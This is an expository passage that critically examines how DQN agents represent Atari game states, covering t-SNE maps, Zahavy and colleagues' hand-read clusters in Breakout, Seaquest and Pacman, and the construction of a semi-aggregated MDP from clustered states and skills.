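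The limit is stricter when $W$ is smaller, but Mnih and colleagues do not report $W$. If $W$ times the typical distance between neighbours exceeded the whole range of values, the inequality would rule out nothing. But two states reach the bound only if their hidden states differ exactly along the longest weight vector. If they differ in a random direction in 512 dimensions, an action value typically differs by only about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 4%, of the bound for that action. Real differences between hidden states are not random, however, because the error signal that reaches the hidden layer during training points along the weights $w_a$ of the action taken.

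In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) measured how steeply value changes between representations. They divided the difference in value between two states by the distance between their representations, then averaged this slope over many pairs. For Atari, they used the 3,136 outputs of the last convolutional layer of Rainbow, a successor to the DQN, rather than a layer of 512 units. In Space Invaders, the average slope was 6.908 with random initial weights and 0.228 after training.

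Training therefore seems to make value vary more smoothly across the representation than the architecture guarantees. Some of the thirtyfold drop in slope could come from scale, though. Multiplying all activations by ten, with the values unchanged, would divide the slope by ten without changing the arrangement of the states.

Colouring the map by the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect after each state would be a better test. The output layer does not compute this reward, so the inequality does not force it to vary smoothly. If it also formed patches, they would reflect what happens in the game as well as the network's estimates. Some smoothness would still come from consecutive moments, which have similar hidden states and nearly the same future.

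### Equal values, distant states

The inequality implies that states close together have similar values, but states with similar values can still be far apart. For example, in a network with two hidden units and one action with weights (1, 1), the hidden states (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a value of 10 but are about 14 apart.

The hidden layer has 512 units and a game has at most 18 actions, so at least 494 independent directions in the layer leave every action value unchanged. The activations for two states can differ along any of these directions, as long as none becomes negative, and the agent will still make the same move. Training also does not reward the network for placing states of equal value together.

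Wang and colleagues turn this into a measure called *diversity*, which is high when states with similar values have clearly different representations and low when the distance between representations mostly matches the difference in value. In Atari games, training raised Rainbow's diversity only slightly, to a medium level, so the trained network had not simply sorted the states by value.

The Space Invaders map suggests that value alone does not decide where a state goes. Full screens appear at the top right and nearly cleared screens at the bottom left, although both have high values. The gap on the map is only weak evidence until someone measures the distances between these states in the hidden layer.

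### Screens that look different

Mnih and colleagues expected similar-looking screens to lie close together. The network consists of weighted sums and rectifiers, so a small change in the pixels can move the hidden state only by a limited amount. This is also true before training, although the limit may be loose.

Wang and colleagues compared each state's distance to the next state with its distance to a random one. In Space Invaders and Breakout, untrained networks with random weights already placed successive states fairly close together relative to random pairs. Training weakened this contrast, either because states far apart in time became more alike or because successive states became less alike. They suggest that in games where the agent gradually clears the screen, a well-trained network may represent most states of a well-played game similarly.

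Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) argue in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* that Atari maps cannot show whether states are grouped by meaning or by pixels, because the scenes are fixed. In Space Invaders, for example, two screens at the same phase of a level usually look similar. Zhang and colleagues instead used Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically, so similar situations can look different. In one of these games, CoinRun, a t-SNE map of an agent trained with PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, showed no clear clusters.

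Clusters appeared when the agent was trained with an added module that learns a two-dimensional layout and groups the states. But the module's objective also makes the groups denser in the agent's own features, so we can learn little from this result about how an ordinary DQN arranges states.

The objection is fair for most of the Space Invaders map, but not for the different-looking screens that lie together. Similar pixels cannot explain those, and neither can the inequality, since equal values do not force states together. These screens are the best evidence on the map that the DQN learned in training to ignore some visible differences. The evidence is thin, however, because Mnih and colleagues report "instances" without a count and judged the resemblance of the screens by eye. An untrained network might also place some different-looking screens close together, especially if they differ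 in only a few pixels. A stronger test would take many pairs of screens with very different pixels and count how often their hidden states are close, before and after training.

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, come close to such a test. They scanned the brains of six people playing Atari games and ran the game frames through trained DQNs. For each layer, they correlated the distances between frames with the distances between the raw pixels. In Space Invaders the correlation was 0.91 for the first layer and −0.16 for the last hidden layer. This comparison did not use t-SNE, so t-SNE's distortions cannot explain the result.

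Across all pairs of screens, how different two screens look barely predicts how far apart their hidden states are in the last hidden layer. Nearly identical screens may still have nearly identical hidden states, but such pairs are too few to raise the correlation much. The low correlation also does not show that the hidden states are organized by value instead of by pixels.

Cross and colleagues found that the number of ships on the screen explains much of the variation in pixels but has only a marginal effect on people's moves, because the ships directly above the player matter most. A network that only had to choose moves could perhaps do without the total. But a DQN also has to predict value, which differs between full, partly cleared and nearly cleared screens, so its hidden state has to keep some information about the number of ships even where it makes little difference to the next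 move.

### Human play on the agent's map

Mnih and colleagues made another map from two hours of agent play and 30 minutes of human play. They ran both sets of screens through the same DQN and used t-SNE to map all the hidden states together. The states from human play (orange) and agent play (blue) showed similar structure and formed overlapping clusters. They concluded that the DQN's representations generalize to play by policies other than its own, and that the agent follows sequences of states similar to those in human play.

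The overlap suggests that the DQN gives many positions from human play hidden states similar to those it gives positions from its own play. If so, the inequality implies that it also gives them similar values. The person and the agent may have reached nearly the same screens, which is likely early in a level, when both face the same rows of ships. In that case, similar hidden states would be expected, and the network would have had little to generalize. The more interesting possibility is that the screens differ but the network represents them similarly. Telling these cases apart requires the pixel distances between the matched screens.

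The map gives even less support to the claim about sequences. It shows which states occurred but not their order, so two players could visit the same clusters in different orders and produce the same overlap. Arrows between successive states would show the order.

t-SNE's tendency to hide outliers can also exaggerate the overlap. One can avoid this by measuring, in the 512 activations, how far each human state is from the nearest agent state. The distance between states from different games by the agent would serve as a baseline. Counting neighbours is another option. If the recording rate was the same for both, human states make up a fifth of the data, and with complete mixing about 24 of a human state's 30 nearest neighbours would come from the agent. Neighbours in time would lower this number even if the two kinds of play were otherwise alike.

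Cross and colleagues later gave a DQN screens from human play and trained a linear classifier to tell from its hidden layers whether the person was moving left or right. In Space Invaders the classifier was correct 67.9% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the hidden layers carry some information about what people do. The last two hidden layers were the most useful.

Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2025), in *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior*, used the action values instead. They recorded 23 people, fitted a model to six sessions of each person's play and tested it on the seventh. For a baseline DQN in Space Invaders, the predicted and actual moves correlated at 0.20, which is weak but clearly above chance. The correlation did not rise with the DQN's score during training, so it may come more from information about the screen that remains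 in the action values than from a strategy shared with people.

None of this shows that the DQN would play well from a position a human reached. A network could place human states among its own because it fails to detect an important difference between them. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in another Atari game, Amidar, and found that DQNs overestimated the value of positions taken from human play.

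## Reading clusters by hand in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman

The Space Invaders map was coloured only by value and had screenshots for a few points. Readers could see groups of states, but could not work out what the states in a group had in common. Zahavy and colleagues built a tool to find these common features and used it on DQNs trained to play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman.

### Colours, clicks and arrows

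The researchers start with an ordinary trained DQN. While it plays, they record its hidden state, the frame, the action values, the action played, the reward, the time and whether the game has ended. They then use t-SNE to map the hidden states and do the rest of the analysis by hand.

The analyst chooses a quantity and the tool colours every point by it, from blue (low) to red (high). Some quantities, such as value and time, exist in every game. The others are hand-crafted features, and a researcher has to write separate code for each game to extract them from the frames. In Breakout, one feature records whether the wall has a tunnel, which the code approximates by checking for at least one empty column of bricks. The analyst can also show only the points with a certain feature. Clicking a point shows its frame with a *saliency map*, an overlay that marks the pixels where a small change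 would alter the predicted value most. Two buttons step forwards and backwards through the game from that frame.

Zahavy and colleagues draw arrows between successive states on a three-dimensional map to show movement. If the agent enters a region through one clear area and leaves through another, they call the region an option, or skill. If the skill always ends in the same state, they call it a *landmark option*. The arrows show where the skill starts and ends. Its policy is still the DQN's usual one, and the analyst describes what that policy does in the region.

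The method sets no threshold for how clear an entry or exit has to be, so the analyst must judge. One of the paper's three anonymous reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which made the reviews public, complained that the two-dimensional and three-dimensional maps are hard to compare. t-SNE computes the two maps separately, so a cluster on one has no fixed counterpart on the other. Readers therefore have to trust the analyst that the arrows in one map start from the clusters in the other.

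### Breakout: a tunnel on the left

A good strategy in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball then goes through and bounces above the bricks, where it quickly knocks out many of them and cannot fall past the paddle.

Digging takes time, but it pays even for an agent that discounts the future heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ball hits a brick every 30 decisions from below and every 5 decisions from above, and ignore the fact that the bricks run out. Hitting bricks from below forever then has a value of

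$$\frac{0.99^{30}}{1-0.99^{30}}\approx 2.8$$

and the same formula with 5 in place of 30 gives about 19.4 for a ball above the wall. If $n$ bricks still block the tunnel, the value is

$$V_n = 0.99^{30}\,(1+V_{n-1}),\qquad V_0 \approx 19.4$$

which gives about 9.5 with three bricks to go, 11.9 with two and 15.1 with one. The value should therefore climb as the agent digs and peak when the tunnel opens. Zahavy and colleagues found this pattern on the map.

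The agent digs the tunnel in three clusters. The ball is heading for the tunnel in the first, on the right side of the screen in the second, and bouncing back after hitting bricks in the third. Once the agent enters these clusters, it stays in them until the tunnel is open. It then moves to another set of clusters, which differ in whether the ball is above or below the wall. All the arrows from the digging clusters to the later ones pass through a single small area, so Zahavy and colleagues classify the digging as a landmark option.

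Some of this follows from the rules of Breakout. Bricks do not come back until the next screen, so any player who digs a tunnel goes from having no tunnel to having one exactly once per screen, when the last brick in the way disappears. The map shows that the hidden states before and after this moment differ enough for t-SNE to separate them, although t-SNE had no access to the tunnel feature. It also shows that the agent regularly digs on the left. Because recorded games start alike, this habit could be a preference for tunnels or a single well-practised opening. Starting the agent with a half-dug tunnel on the right would help to tell which.

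An emulator fault sometimes lets the ball through the wall before the tunnel is completely open. These states form a separate cluster, with values as high as those of the other states after the tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the DQN's representation depends on the game's dynamics and not only on the pixels. The high values make sense because the ball is above the wall and about to hit many bricks. The DQN also trained in an emulator, so it may well have encountered the fault often enough to learn what follows.

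The separate cluster is weaker evidence, because a ball above a wall with no open column looks unusual, and the pixels alone could set it apart. If the fault occurred only a few times, the cluster might also consist of a few runs of consecutive frames, which t-SNE tends to keep together. Zahavy and colleagues do not report how often it occurred. A representation that followed only the dynamics would arguably have placed these states among the others with the ball above the wall.

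Colouring the map by time revealed a weakness in the agent's play. Some nearby points come from very different times in the same game, so the agent must have kept returning to nearly the same situation. The frames for these points show a wall with only a few bricks left and a ball that bounces in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them. Zahavy and colleagues describe the agent as stuck in a local optimum.

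Discounting may explain this. If the next brick is half a minute away whatever the agent does, it adds only about 0.01 to the value of each action, and small errors in the network's estimates can easily outweigh the differences between those values. The states in this group are far apart in time, so the group cannot be an artefact of overlapping frames. But they look almost the same, so their closeness on the map is little evidence of what the DQN has learned.

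### Seaquest: oxygen and divers

In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers before its oxygen runs out. At first, each enemy is worth 20 points and each rescued diver 50. Surfacing with six divers earns a bonus for the remaining oxygen and raises later rewards, up to 90 points per enemy and 1,000 per diver. Surfacing with one to five divers only refills the oxygen, and the agent loses a life if it surfaces with none.

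The last rule makes Seaquest a useful test of the hidden layer. Having a diver on board changes only a few pixels, but it determines whether the agent survives surfacing or loses a life. Zahavy and colleagues found that the map separates states by whether there is a diver on board and by how much oxygen is left. The agent's behaviour is consistent with this separation, since it surfaces to refuel when it has a diver, but without one it rises towards the surface as the oxygen falls and has learned not to surface completely.

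This behaviour is stronger evidence than the clusters. The hidden state determines the action values, so if the agent reliably goes up in one case and stays down in the other, the two hidden states have to differ. The map also shows that they differ enough to affect which states are neighbours.

The analysts identified the trip to the surface as a skill. It starts when the agent collects a diver, and the oxygen level at that moment determines where the agent joins the path on the map. An agent with plenty of oxygen joins at the start and keeps shooting as usual, while one with less joins further along. When the oxygen reaches a critical level, the submarine rises, and all the arrows lead through one exit cluster to a group of states in which the oxygen bar fills up. On the map coloured by oxygen, that group looks like a rainbow because the level rises so fast.

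In a second refuelling region, the agent goes up for air before it has used up its oxygen. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that it did not learn to refuel perfectly. But the agent also took random actions during the recordings, and a submarine near the surface may need only a few upward moves to reach it. The recorded data could settle this, because they contain both the action values and the action played. The policy is at fault if "up" had the highest value when the submarine surfaced too early; otherwise, the random actions were responsible.

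The map also showed in some detail what the agent never learned. Filtering the points by position showed that the agent never visits the bottom third of the screen, and filtering by divers showed that it never has more than two on board. So in the recorded games it never received the large bonus for surfacing with six divers. The value of a state rises with the remaining oxygen and varies with the number of enemies, but it isn't higher when a diver is in the water or on board, or just before refuelling.

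Zahavy and colleagues attribute the agent's neglect of divers to delayed rewards and reward clipping. Destroying an enemy earns a reward immediately, while collecting divers earns one only after the agent has collected six and surfaced. Six divers at 50 points each are worth as much as 15 enemies at 20 points each. After clipping, they count for no more than six enemies if the points for each diver arrive separately, and for fewer if the points for several arrive together. Clipping also removes the later increases in the value of enemies, since an enemy counts as 1 whether it is worth 20 points or 90.

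*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested Double DQN, a close successor of the DQN, with Pop-Art, a method that rescales the training targets so that rewards no longer need clipping. Removing the clipping this way did not solve Seaquest, where the score fell from about 16,500 to 10,900, though Pop-Art also changes the training in other ways.

Discounting could explain why having a diver on board adds so little to the estimated value. If the agent will not need the diver for another half a minute, the gains from refuelling are heavily discounted. But discounting should also leave values high just before refuelling, when a full tank is only a second or two away. The low values there look like an error in the DQN's estimates, unless the agent often fails to refuel.

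Zahavy and colleagues also claim that the agent sometimes mistakes a diver for an enemy. They base this on three saliency maps, including one in which the diver stands out while the agent shoots at it. One ICML reviewer could not tell the divers from the enemies in these pictures. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) developed another kind of saliency map because the type used here was generally of poor quality. The agent may confuse divers with enemies, but three pictures are not enough to establish it.

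The DQN is clearly weak in Seaquest. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) puts it at 26% of the human level there, compared with 1,327% in Breakout. *Rainbow* (2017) reports 15,899 points in Seaquest for the Rainbow agent, a successor to the DQN, and later agents score close to a million. The missing divers are therefore a finding about one network from 2015 and don't reveal a limit of agents that learn from reward.

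### Pacman: four corners in a fixed order

The agent in Pacman moves through a maze and eats bricks while ghosts chase it. Each corner holds a bonus brick, which also makes the ghosts harmless for a short time. The researchers programmed features for the agent's position and direction, the number of bricks left, the distance to the nearest ghost, the number of lives, whether the ghosts are harmless, and whether a bonus box is visible.

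The clusters on the map differ mainly in the number of bricks left, and the frames within a cluster share a pattern of bricks and a location in the maze. The clusters show that the agent first heads to the bottom-left corner and takes the bonus brick there, then goes to the top right, the bottom right and finally the top left. A histogram of when it takes each bonus brick confirms that the order and timing are regular. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned a policy based on location, which focuses on the bonus bricks while avoiding the ghosts.

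The route is well supported, partly because the histogram does not depend on t-SNE. The agent's focus on bonus bricks is less certain. Reward clipping gives a bonus brick the same value as any other, so the DQN's only reason to prefer one is its effect on the ghosts. Since the emulator adds no randomness, an agent that has learned one good sequence of moves will reach the corners in the same order and at similar times whether or not it aims for them. Moving one bonus brick elsewhere in the maze would help test whether the agent seeks them out.

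The clusters are also less surprising than they look. Bricks disappear during the game and do not return, so the number left roughly tracks elapsed time. Grouping states by bricks is therefore close to grouping them by time, which t-SNE may do anyway when consecutive frames have similar hidden states. The published maps do not show which game each state came from, so a reader cannot tell whether a cluster combines many games or is a single stretch of play.

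In one Pacman cluster, few bricks remain and the agent stays in the top-left corner. Zahavy and colleagues call this hiding from the ghosts. But the agent has just taken its last bonus brick in that corner, so it may stay because no food is near enough to make any direction look better than another. Their features include the distance to the nearest ghost, which could help distinguish these explanations. The agent is probably avoiding the ghosts if it leaves the corner when one approaches and returns afterwards, but it isn't hiding if it stays however close they get.

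Another cluster contains states in which a bonus box worth 100 points is visible in the maze. The box appears only occasionally, and these states have low values. In an early draft, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that the agent had not yet learned the right value function. An ICML reviewer asked whether they had used the standard DQN, which clips its rewards, and this led them to attribute the low values to clipping in the published version. Clipping makes the box worth 1 to the agent, the same as an ordinary brick, so a low value can be correct.

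Clipping explains why the box does not make these states valuable, but the box still adds a small reward, so something else must make their values lower than elsewhere. Perhaps few bricks remain nearby when the box appears, which one could check by comparing states with and without the box that have the same number of bricks left. For the related game Ms. Pacman, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* found that Double DQN's score rose from 2,711 to 4,964 with Pop-Art and unclipped rewards. Clipping may therefore hurt performance in games of this type, unlike in Seaquest.

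Later scores for Pacman itself are harder to find, because many tables list only Ms. Pacman. For Ms. Pacman, *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports 31,403 for its own agent and 456,123 for Go-Explore, an agent built for exploration. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general vision-language models on 20 Atari games, including Pacman, in 30-second runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 32 points in Pacman and between 4 and 5 in Breakout. Agents trained for a single game, as the DQN was, came first in 14 of the 16 games for which the study included one.

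### Compared with watching replays

Someone who watched all two hours of recorded play would probably notice the tunnel and the route through the maze, but could easily miss a ball that slips through the wall too early or a submarine that surfaces with air to spare. On a map, such events can form a separate cluster, and the analyst can see what it contains in a few clicks, without knowing in advance what to look for. This is the method's clearest advantage. One ICML reviewer agreed that it can be faster than watching many replays, although nobody timed the two.

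Other findings did not need t-SNE. A table of positions and diver counts would have shown that the submarine never goes to the bottom and never carries more than two divers. The useful part of the tool here was the hand-crafted features, which someone first had to think of and program.

The same reviewer's main criticism was that the process remains largely manual. A person must choose the features, look at the screenshots and decide what a cluster means. No second analyst labelled the maps independently, so it is unclear whether another person would have drawn the same boundaries or found the same skills.

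Related states can also end up in several clusters, as the reviewer noted, and the boundaries are not always obvious. On the published Seaquest map, the label for one kind of refuelling appears in four places. On the Pacman map, the label for a visible bonus box appears in three. So the number of clusters is not the number of situations the agent distinguishes. An analyst gives separate clusters the same label because their frames share something a person can see, but the DQN may treat them differently.

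### First frames, last frames and the score

Zahavy and colleagues used the maps to describe the agents and to look for faults in how the DQN models a game. They examined the states at the beginning and end of a game and the digits of the score.

They found that all terminal states lie in a single zone of the map and took this as a sign that the DQN handles them correctly. But terminal states often look alike, which could also explain the grouping. In Seaquest, the submarine turns black and white, gives way to drops and disappears, and the map has a separate cluster for each of these pictures. The DQN is supposed to learn that no reward follows the end of a game. The location of the states on the map does not show whether it has, so one has to compare the predicted values with the last reward.

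The early draft also proposed improving how the DQN handles terminal states by setting the target to zero when the next state is terminal. An ICML reviewer asked whether the DQN already did this. It does, and the published version states the rule but drops the proposal.

Initial states also lie in isolated zones, but Zahavy and colleagues think the network predicts the wrong values for them. The blank frames in the first inputs are enough to explain the isolation, but the claim about the values is harder to assess. A reviewer asked how one could tell that the values were wrong, and the published version does not compare them with the rewards that followed.

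Even if the values are wrong, the damage is probably small. The padded inputs affect only three decisions, or a fifth of a second. Their values also have little influence on the rest of training. The target for a state includes the value of the next state, but only padded states lead to padded states, so errors in their values cannot pass through the targets to ordinary play. The errors could still have some effect through the weights that all states share. Zahavy and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with copies of the first frame instead of zeros, but they did not test this.

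A network that relies on the score digits might fail to recognise a situation it has already mastered. When the agent clears the first wall in Breakout, a second one appears, and the screen looks the same as at the start except for the score. Zahavy and colleagues present saliency maps in which the score stands out, and they note that the best agents of the time scored around 450 in Breakout, about half the maximum.

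The early draft included another piece of evidence, from Seaquest. When the score went from three digits to four, the agent's state jumped a long way across the three-dimensional map, and the draft attributed the jump to the extra digit. An ICML reviewer noticed that a pink object also disappeared from the screen in the same step and asked how the researchers knew which change had caused the jump. The published version leaves the example out. Even without the pink object, a long jump would have been weak evidence, since t-SNE can place states far apart on the map when they are close together in the hidden layer.

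The argument from the Breakout scores also has a gap. Zahavy and colleagues give the maximum as 896 points, or two screens of 448, a figure that may come from the arcade machine's manual, which they link to. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) says the Atari version has six rows of bricks and is won at 864 points, so each of the two screens is worth 432. *Rainbow* lists an average DQN score of 385.5, so the average game ended before the first screen was clear, and the agent can have had only limited practice on the second. The endless bouncing with a few bricks left, which the map revealed, explains the low maximum at least as well as the score digits do.

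Reliance on the digits is not necessarily a fault either, because on the first screen the score indicates how much of the wall is gone, which helps predict future reward. The score becomes misleading only on the second screen. Pasting a different score into recorded frames would directly test whether it changes the agent's preferred action. Zahavy and colleagues suggest training an agent that cannot see the score, but they did not do so. Their long 2017 version still lists this and the copied first frame as ideas for others to investigate.

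The more ambitious proposals also remained untested. These were to learn a separate control rule for each cluster and to train the agent more on clusters where it does badly. One reviewer would have liked to see such ideas implemented, because better play would have shown that the maps are useful for more than description.

Later agents did get through the second screen. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) lists scores of 837 to 864 for R2D2, a 2019 successor of the DQN with a memory, and 864 for MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game. If these agents saw the whole screen, as the DQN did, then an agent can get through it despite the visible digits. A program of explicit rules, without a neural network, can do it too. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote such a program for Breakout and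 revised it over several rounds, raising its score from 387 to 507, then 839 and finally 864.

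## From clusters to a semi-aggregated MDP

The clusters and skills an analyst finds by reading a map by hand depend partly on the analyst's judgement. Zahavy and colleagues at the Technion wanted a procedure that finds both automatically and joins them into a graph, the SAMDP. The procedure works only if the states already lie in suitable places, as they demonstrated with the maze in which an agent fetches a ball.

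### Unfolding the maze

The agent's state is $(x, y, b)$, where the marker $b$ is 0 before the agent reaches the ball and 1 afterwards. The researchers had trained the agent with a method that learns skills, so they knew where each skill began and ended and could compare the clusters with the skills.

Clustering by position grouped states from the outward and return journeys together. Adding $b$ as a third coordinate would hardly have helped, because a visit to a square on the way out would be only 1 away from a visit to the same square on the way back. That is no more than a single step through the maze, so a cluster several squares wide would still contain both.

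Zahavy and colleagues instead mirrored the return journey:

$$\phi(x,y,b)=\begin{cases}(x,\,y) & \text{if } b=0\\ (2L-x,\,y) & \text{if } b=1\end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the width of the maze. If the maze is 10 squares wide, a square at $x=3$ stays at 3 on the way out and moves to 17 on the way back, so the two visits are 14 apart. Squares near the right-hand wall hardly move. If the ball lies there, the walk becomes a continuous path from the original maze into its mirror image, but if the ball lies at $x=5$, the path jumps from 5 to 15 when the agent reaches it.

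After this change, the clusters matched the skills. The moves inside a cluster showed how the agent carried out a skill, and the moves between clusters showed the order of the skills.

The researchers could mirror the right half of the walk because they knew that the ball mattered. For an Atari game, they rely on the DQN's hidden layer to have learned a similar separation. The Seaquest map gives some support for this, since it separates states with a diver on board from states without one. But a DQN may not separate every pair of situations that a person would want separated. If the hidden layer or t-SNE mixes two of them, the clusters will mix them too.

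### Clustering with a time window

For the Atari games, the researchers cluster states by their two t-SNE coordinates and the DQN's value. They rescale each of the three to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that the value counts as much as either coordinate. They also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE and rescaling in other ways, but chose this version because it was fast and they liked the results.

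Because the clustering includes the value, two states at the same place on the map can end up in different clusters if their values differ. The values within each cluster are therefore fairly uniform partly by construction. The two map axes are also rescaled separately, although the axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning. If the map is longer in one direction than in another, rotating it before rescaling changes the distances between points and possibly the clusters.

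The clustering builds on *K-means*, an algorithm that divides points among $K$ clusters. It starts with $K$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means doesn't use the order of the points, so if the agent's path enters another cluster for a single frame, the graph gains one transition out and one back.

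To prevent this, the Technion group compares a whole stretch of play with each centre. A state $x_t$ goes to the cluster whose centre $\mu_i$ gives the smallest sum

$$\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w}\|x_j-\mu_i\|^2$$

The window contains the state and the $w$ states on either side of it in the same game. Ben Zrihem and colleagues used $w=2$, so the window covers five decisions, or a third of a second.

The rule is simpler than it looks. If $\bar x_t$ is the average of the points in the window, the sum splits into two parts:

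$$\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w}\|x_j-\mu_i\|^2=(2w+1)\,\|\bar x_t-\mu_i\|^2+\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w}\|x_j-\bar x_t\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every cluster, so it does not affect the choice. The rule therefore smooths the agent's path with a moving average and assigns each state by its smoothed position.

Suppose a map has one coordinate and two centres, at 0 and 10, and five successive states lie at 1, 1, 7, 1 and 1. Ordinary K-means assigns the middle state to the centre at 10. With $w=2$, its smoothed position is 2.2, so it is assigned to the centre at 0, like its neighbours. Smoothing preserves a lasting change. If the states lie at 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, the smoothed positions on either side of the jump are 4 and 6, so the border between the clusters still falls at the jump.

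Smoothing can also remove real events. In this example, it removes a visit to the other centre that lasts only one or two decisions. Important moments in a game can be that short, such as when the ball hits the paddle.

The window can also assign states to a cluster that the agent never entered. If the last example had a third centre at 5, the smoothed positions 4 and 6 would be closest to it, so those two states would go to its cluster. This error requires a long jump on the map with another cluster in between. t-SNE can produce such jumps by tearing a continuous path.

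Ordinary K-means always converges because both steps reduce the same sum of squared distances. The modified version isn't guaranteed to converge, because it assigns states by their smoothed positions but moves each centre to the average of their original positions. This may matter little in practice, but it is a reason to check whether repeated runs give the same clusters.

Baram and colleagues also describe a variant that favours simple graphs directly. It measures complexity by the *entropy*

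$$e=-\sum_i |C_i|\sum_j P_{ij}\ln P_{ij}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of states in cluster $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the share of transitions from $i$ that lead to $j$. A cluster that always leads to the same next cluster adds nothing. One that leads to two others equally often adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for each of its states. When the algorithm assigns a state, it adds a penalty to the squared distance if the assignment would raise the entropy. A state near a border then goes to whichever cluster keeps the graph simpler, even if the other centre is slightly nearer. A large enough penalty would produce a simple graph almost regardless of how the agent played, so the simplicity of such a graph would be weak evidence about the agent. For their Atari experiments, Baram and colleagues used the time window.

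Both variants put every state into one of the $K$ clusters, including states that resemble no others. *Divergent Paths* (2026) builds a similar graph from recordings of language-model agents, but its clustering method sets the number of clusters automatically and leaves some steps unassigned. Those steps go into a separate outlier state.

### Defining a skill by where it ends

After the clustering, each game is a sequence of cluster labels. The Technion group defines a skill by two of them:

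$$\sigma_{ij}=\langle c_i,\ \pi_{ij},\ c_j\rangle$$

The agent enters cluster $c_i$, follows the policy $\pi_{ij}$ for $k$ steps, and arrives in a different cluster $c_j$. With 20 clusters, there are at most $20\times 19=380$ such skills.

This definition adapts the idea of an option from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which made options the basis of planning with skills. In that framework, the agent itself selects each option.

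A DQN picks each action by the same rule and does not select skills, so the skills "from A to B" and "from A to C" differ only in the states the agent passes through and in any random moves. An observer can tell which skill the agent is using only when it leaves A. The SAMDP therefore groups stretches of past play by their outcome, and it would take further evidence to show that anything inside the network corresponds to a choice between the two skills.

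Since the end cluster is part of the definition, a skill always leads to the same place. All the uncertainty is in which skill comes next. The researchers estimate this by counting. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of times the agent left cluster $i$ for cluster $j$, then

$$P_{ij}=\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_m N_{im}}$$

Zahavy and colleagues call these frequencies the agent's SAMDP policy.

The skill's length $k_{ij}$ is the average number of states the agent visits from when it enters cluster $i$ until it leaves for cluster $j$. The skill's reward $R_{ij}$ is the average discounted reward the agent collects along the way, as in an SMDP.

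The researchers then simplify the graph by ignoring transitions after visits shorter than two steps, which Baram and colleagues call flickers, and removing transitions with a probability below 0.1. This removes accidental moves that could otherwise fill the graph with arrows. The probability threshold also limits each cluster to at most ten outgoing arrows.

Rare transitions can be important. Suppose the agent loses the ball in 5% of its departures from a cluster. The graph would omit this transition, yet over 14 departures the agent would more likely than not lose the ball at least once. The papers do not state whether the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the missing probability affects the values as if the game had ended with no further reward.

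### An example with two games

Suppose the agent plays two short games and the clustering labels their states

AAABBCCCC and AAABBBAACC

The agent leaves A three times, twice for B and once for C. It leaves B twice, once for A and once for C. It never leaves C, where both games end.

| Skill | Times seen | Probability | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2/3 | 3 |
| A to C | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
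| B to C | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B to A | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |

No visit is shorter than two steps and no probability is below 0.1, so the graph keeps all four skills.

The value of a cluster follows from the same reasoning as the Bellman relation for single actions. The agent collects the reward of its next skill and then has the value of the cluster where that skill ends, discounted by the time it took. Averaging over the possible skills gives

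$$V_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij}+\gamma^{k_{ij}}V_j\right)$$

Let the discount be 0.9, let the agent collect no rewards on the way, and let C be worth 10. Then

$$V_A=\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.9^3\,V_B+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0.9^2\cdot 10=0.486\,V_B+2.7$$

$$V_B=\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.9^2\cdot 10+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.9^3\,V_A=4.05+0.3645\,V_A$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V_A\approx 5.67$, and then $V_B\approx 6.12$. B has a slightly higher value because the agent is more likely to go straight to C from B than from A.

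Using the mean length to calculate the discount causes a small error when a skill's duration varies. Sutton and colleagues instead average the discount over the possible durations. Suppose a skill takes 10 steps half the time and 110 steps the other half, with the DQN's discount of 0.99. The average discount is about 0.62, but using the mean length of 60 steps gives $0.99^{60}$, or about 0.55. The SAMDP would therefore undervalue what comes after the skill by about 11%. In the example with two games, each skill always takes the same time, so the two methods give the same result.

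### A wrong sign in the published equation

A graph with 20 clusters has 20 such equations, and matrix notation solves them all at once. Let $r_i=\sum_j P_{ij}R_{ij}$ be the average reward of the next skill from cluster $i$, and let $M$ be the matrix with entries $M_{ij}=\gamma^{k_{ij}}P_{ij}$. Then

$$V=r+MV$$

Moving $MV$ to the left gives $(I-M)V=r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and therefore

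$$V=(I-M)^{-1}r$$

The equations always have a solution. Each row of $P$ adds up to at most 1 and every skill takes at least one step, so each row of $M$ adds up to at most $\gamma$, which is below 1.

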